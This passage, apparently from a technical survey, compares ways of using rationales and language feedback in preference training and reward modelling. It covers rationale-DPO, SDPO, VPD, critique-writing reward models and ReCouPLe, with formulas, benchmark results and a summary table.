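The most useful comparison for rationale-DPO is between the second and last columns. Both methods let the model read critiques and revise its answers during training, but only feedback modelling adds the prediction loss. This addition improves results by a very large margin on two of the three puzzles and by about four to six points in mathematics. So learning to predict explanations can improve a model's answers even when those answers don't include an explanation.

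This may not carry over to preference training. Song and colleagues argue that the critiques help because successes are rare at first and rewards alone provide little information. DPO does not have this problem, since every pair provides a gradient from the start. The critiques also came from a much larger model, and the study does not test feedback modelling with shuffled or empty critiques.

It does include such a test for self-distillation. Replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct made the model do worse on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the critiques mattered. Song and colleagues caution that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and would probably need filtering.

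### Training the model to use feedback

In SDPO, the quality of the targets depends on how well the model already interprets feedback. As the model improves, reading the feedback changes its predictions less, and the training signal weakens. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) therefore also trains the model to use feedback. Its method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), alternates between two kinds of updates.

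The teacher update uses a preference loss. For an attempt y with feedback f, the implicit reward is

r̃ = β log( π(y | x, f) / π(y | x) )

This is DPO's formula with the feedback in the prompt of the upper term and the current student as the reference model. DPO itself doesn't fit, because it needs two answers to the same prompt and each attempt here has its own feedback. VPD instead uses a loss for single answers, similar in spirit to KTO:

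- for a successful attempt: −log σ(r̃ − δ)
- for a failed attempt: −log σ(δ − r̃)

The threshold δ is a running estimate of the midpoint between the average rewards of successful and failed attempts. After this update, reading the feedback should make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The student update then works as in SDPO. The same network is both teacher and student, so VPD doesn't need a second model in memory.

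With Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, GRPO reached 45.6 per cent, SDPO 47.3 and VPD 49.6. The difference between VPD and SDPO is three problems out of 131. SDPO's lead over GRPO was 7.6 points in the paper that introduced SDPO but 1.7 here, mainly because the GRPO baseline did better.

The gains on science questions look more solid. VPD had the highest average for all three models tested. With Qwen3-8B, for example, it averaged 77.2 per cent, compared with 74.4 for SDPO and 73.1 for GRPO. It also beat SDPO when the feedback was the model's own critique of its failed attempts. But VPD is sensitive to how often the teacher is updated. With Qwen3-1.7B, it averaged 74.3 per cent with one teacher update for every five student updates, 70.2 with one for every student update, and 69.3 with one for every ten. GRPO averaged 69.8, so VPD had little or no advantage at the last two frequencies.

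Li and colleagues also report two failures. When training started from a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, SDPO's performance fell to near zero. VPD delayed the decline but still ended with lower performance than GRPO. The same happened in mathematics, where GRPO reached 83.8 per cent on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues suspect that imprecise feedback makes the model copy flawed intermediate steps and explore less. The self-distillation method of Song and colleagues did improve performance in mathematics, perhaps because it rewards revised answers only when they are correct.

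At deployment, all these models need only the prompt, without feedback or a critique. The methods suit tasks where a reasonably capable model can make fresh attempts and feedback can show what is wrong with them, as with code that comes with tests. They don't help a developer who has only a fixed set of preference pairs.

### Critiques in the reward model

A rationale can also improve the reward model instead of the policy. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to write a critique of an answer before scoring it. The later *MM-RLHF* reward model does the same.

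Each training record holds a prompt, two answers, a label marking the preferred answer, and a critique of each answer. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the two answers' scores plus a weighted NLL on the critiques. The reward model first learns to reproduce critiques from a stronger model. It then writes its own critiques and learns to score answers from those, because it won't have the stronger model's critiques when it is used.

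Writing critiques raised the RewardBench accuracy of reward models based on Llama 3 by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 at 70 billion. But the HelpSteer2 judge did slightly better without writing a justification first. Human annotators' brief reasons may be less useful for this purpose than a strong model's detailed critiques.

The reward model writes a critique for every answer it scores, which makes scoring much slower. This doesn't slow the policy for its users, because the reward model runs only during training or data labelling. The method suits developers who want better labels for new DPO pairs, or who run online training and can tolerate slower scoring.

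### A reason as a direction

A critique gives the reward model more to read, but it doesn't stop the score from depending on a misleading cue. ReCouPLe, the method of *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, addresses this directly. Its records contain two robot movements, a label and a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each movement into a vector φ. The part of φ that points in the direction of the reason is

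φ_∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

and the remainder is φ − φ_∥. The reward is the product of φ with a vector for the task, so it splits into two corresponding parts. Suppose that the chosen movement in training always involves a large red cube and the rejected one a small blue cube. An ordinary reward model might learn the following numbers, invented for illustration.

| Movement | Reward along "larger" | Remaining reward | Total |
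|---|---|---|---|
| Training: picks large red cube (chosen) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Training: picks small blue cube (rejected) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test: picks large blue cube (correct) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Test: picks small red cube (wrong) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The totals rank the training pair correctly, but the reward for red reverses the order in the test. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the part along the reason. Its strict version also penalises the squared difference between the remaining parts, here (3 − 0)² = 9. Once training has made those parts equal, the large cube gets the higher reward whatever its colour. A relaxed version requires only that the part along the reason separate the pair more strongly than the remainder does. Another term keeps the part along the reason from becoming the whole reward.

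The experiments test this kind of reversal. In simulated cube tasks, size and colour matched perfectly within each task during training, and the test swapped the colours. In another pair of tasks, the misleading cue was the background colour. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, averaged over three runs. All models in the table learned from two tasks at once.

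| Reversed test | No reasons | Reason as an added loss | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube, from object positions | 60.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Place the larger cube, from object positions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 80.7 |
| Pick up the larger cube, from images | 16.7 | 29.0 | 70.7 | 43.3 |
| Push the larger cube, from images | 67.3 | 81.3 | 98.7 | 92.7 |
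| Push, background swapped | 36.7 | – | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Push around a wall, background swapped | 22.7 | – | 76.0 | 90.0 |

Scores far below 50 per cent mean that the model followed the misleading cue. Adding a loss for the reason without separating the two parts of the reward helped much less than ReCouPLe. Rationale-DPO may have the same weakness, because it also adds a loss without controlling what else the preference loss can learn, although predicting a text is a different task from scoring a reason. However, when the models learned four cube tasks from object positions, both versions of ReCouPLe were less accurate than the baselines on the pulling task.

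The strict version works best when one reason explains all the pairs, as in the cube tasks. The relaxed version did better in the background tests, where each task had four or five possible reasons. The strict version also needed few reasons. Its accuracy on the first test was 78.3 per cent when only a quarter of the pairs had a reason, compared with 82.0 per cent when every pair had one. Rewording the reason in 16 ways raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent.

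These experiments used simulated robots, not language models, and all the reasons were synthetic and agreed with the true basis of the preference. People's reasons are less reliable. A developer could try the idea on text by encoding answers instead of movements and using short, recurring reasons such as "contains a factual error". The resulting reward model could then label new pairs for DPO without more reasons. This would be worth the effort if a misleading cue correlates with the preferred answer throughout the dataset and the developer can't collect pairs where it doesn't.

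### The methods compared

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Change to the core algorithm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale term | Preference pairs with a rationale for each | About twice the training computation, nothing extra at deployment | One added loss, preference loss unchanged | Weak to moderate: one DPO study with models up to 8 billion parameters, plus indirect support from feedback modelling |
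| Reasoning inside the answer | Pairs of complete solutions, usually with a way to check the final answer | Many samples per question in training, longer output at deployment | None, though an NLL term on the chosen output helps | Moderate: large gains in mathematics, but fine-tuning on answers alone often beat CREST |
| Feedback as temporary context | Questions, fresh attempts and informative feedback | Small overhead over GRPO for SDPO, 30 to 55 per cent more than SDPO for VPD, nothing extra at deployment | Replaces preference training with online training | Moderate for code, science and puzzles, with reported failures in mathematics and on base models |
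| Reward model that writes critiques | Preference pairs with a critique of each answer | A generated critique for every score | DPO unchanged if the reward model only labels pairs | Moderate: gains at two model sizes, but a contrary result with human reasons |
| Reason as a direction (ReCouPLe) | Preference pairs, some with short recurring reasons | A separate reward model, then policy training | New reward model losses, DPO unchanged if it only labels pairs | Strong under reversed correlations in simulated robot tasks, none for language models |
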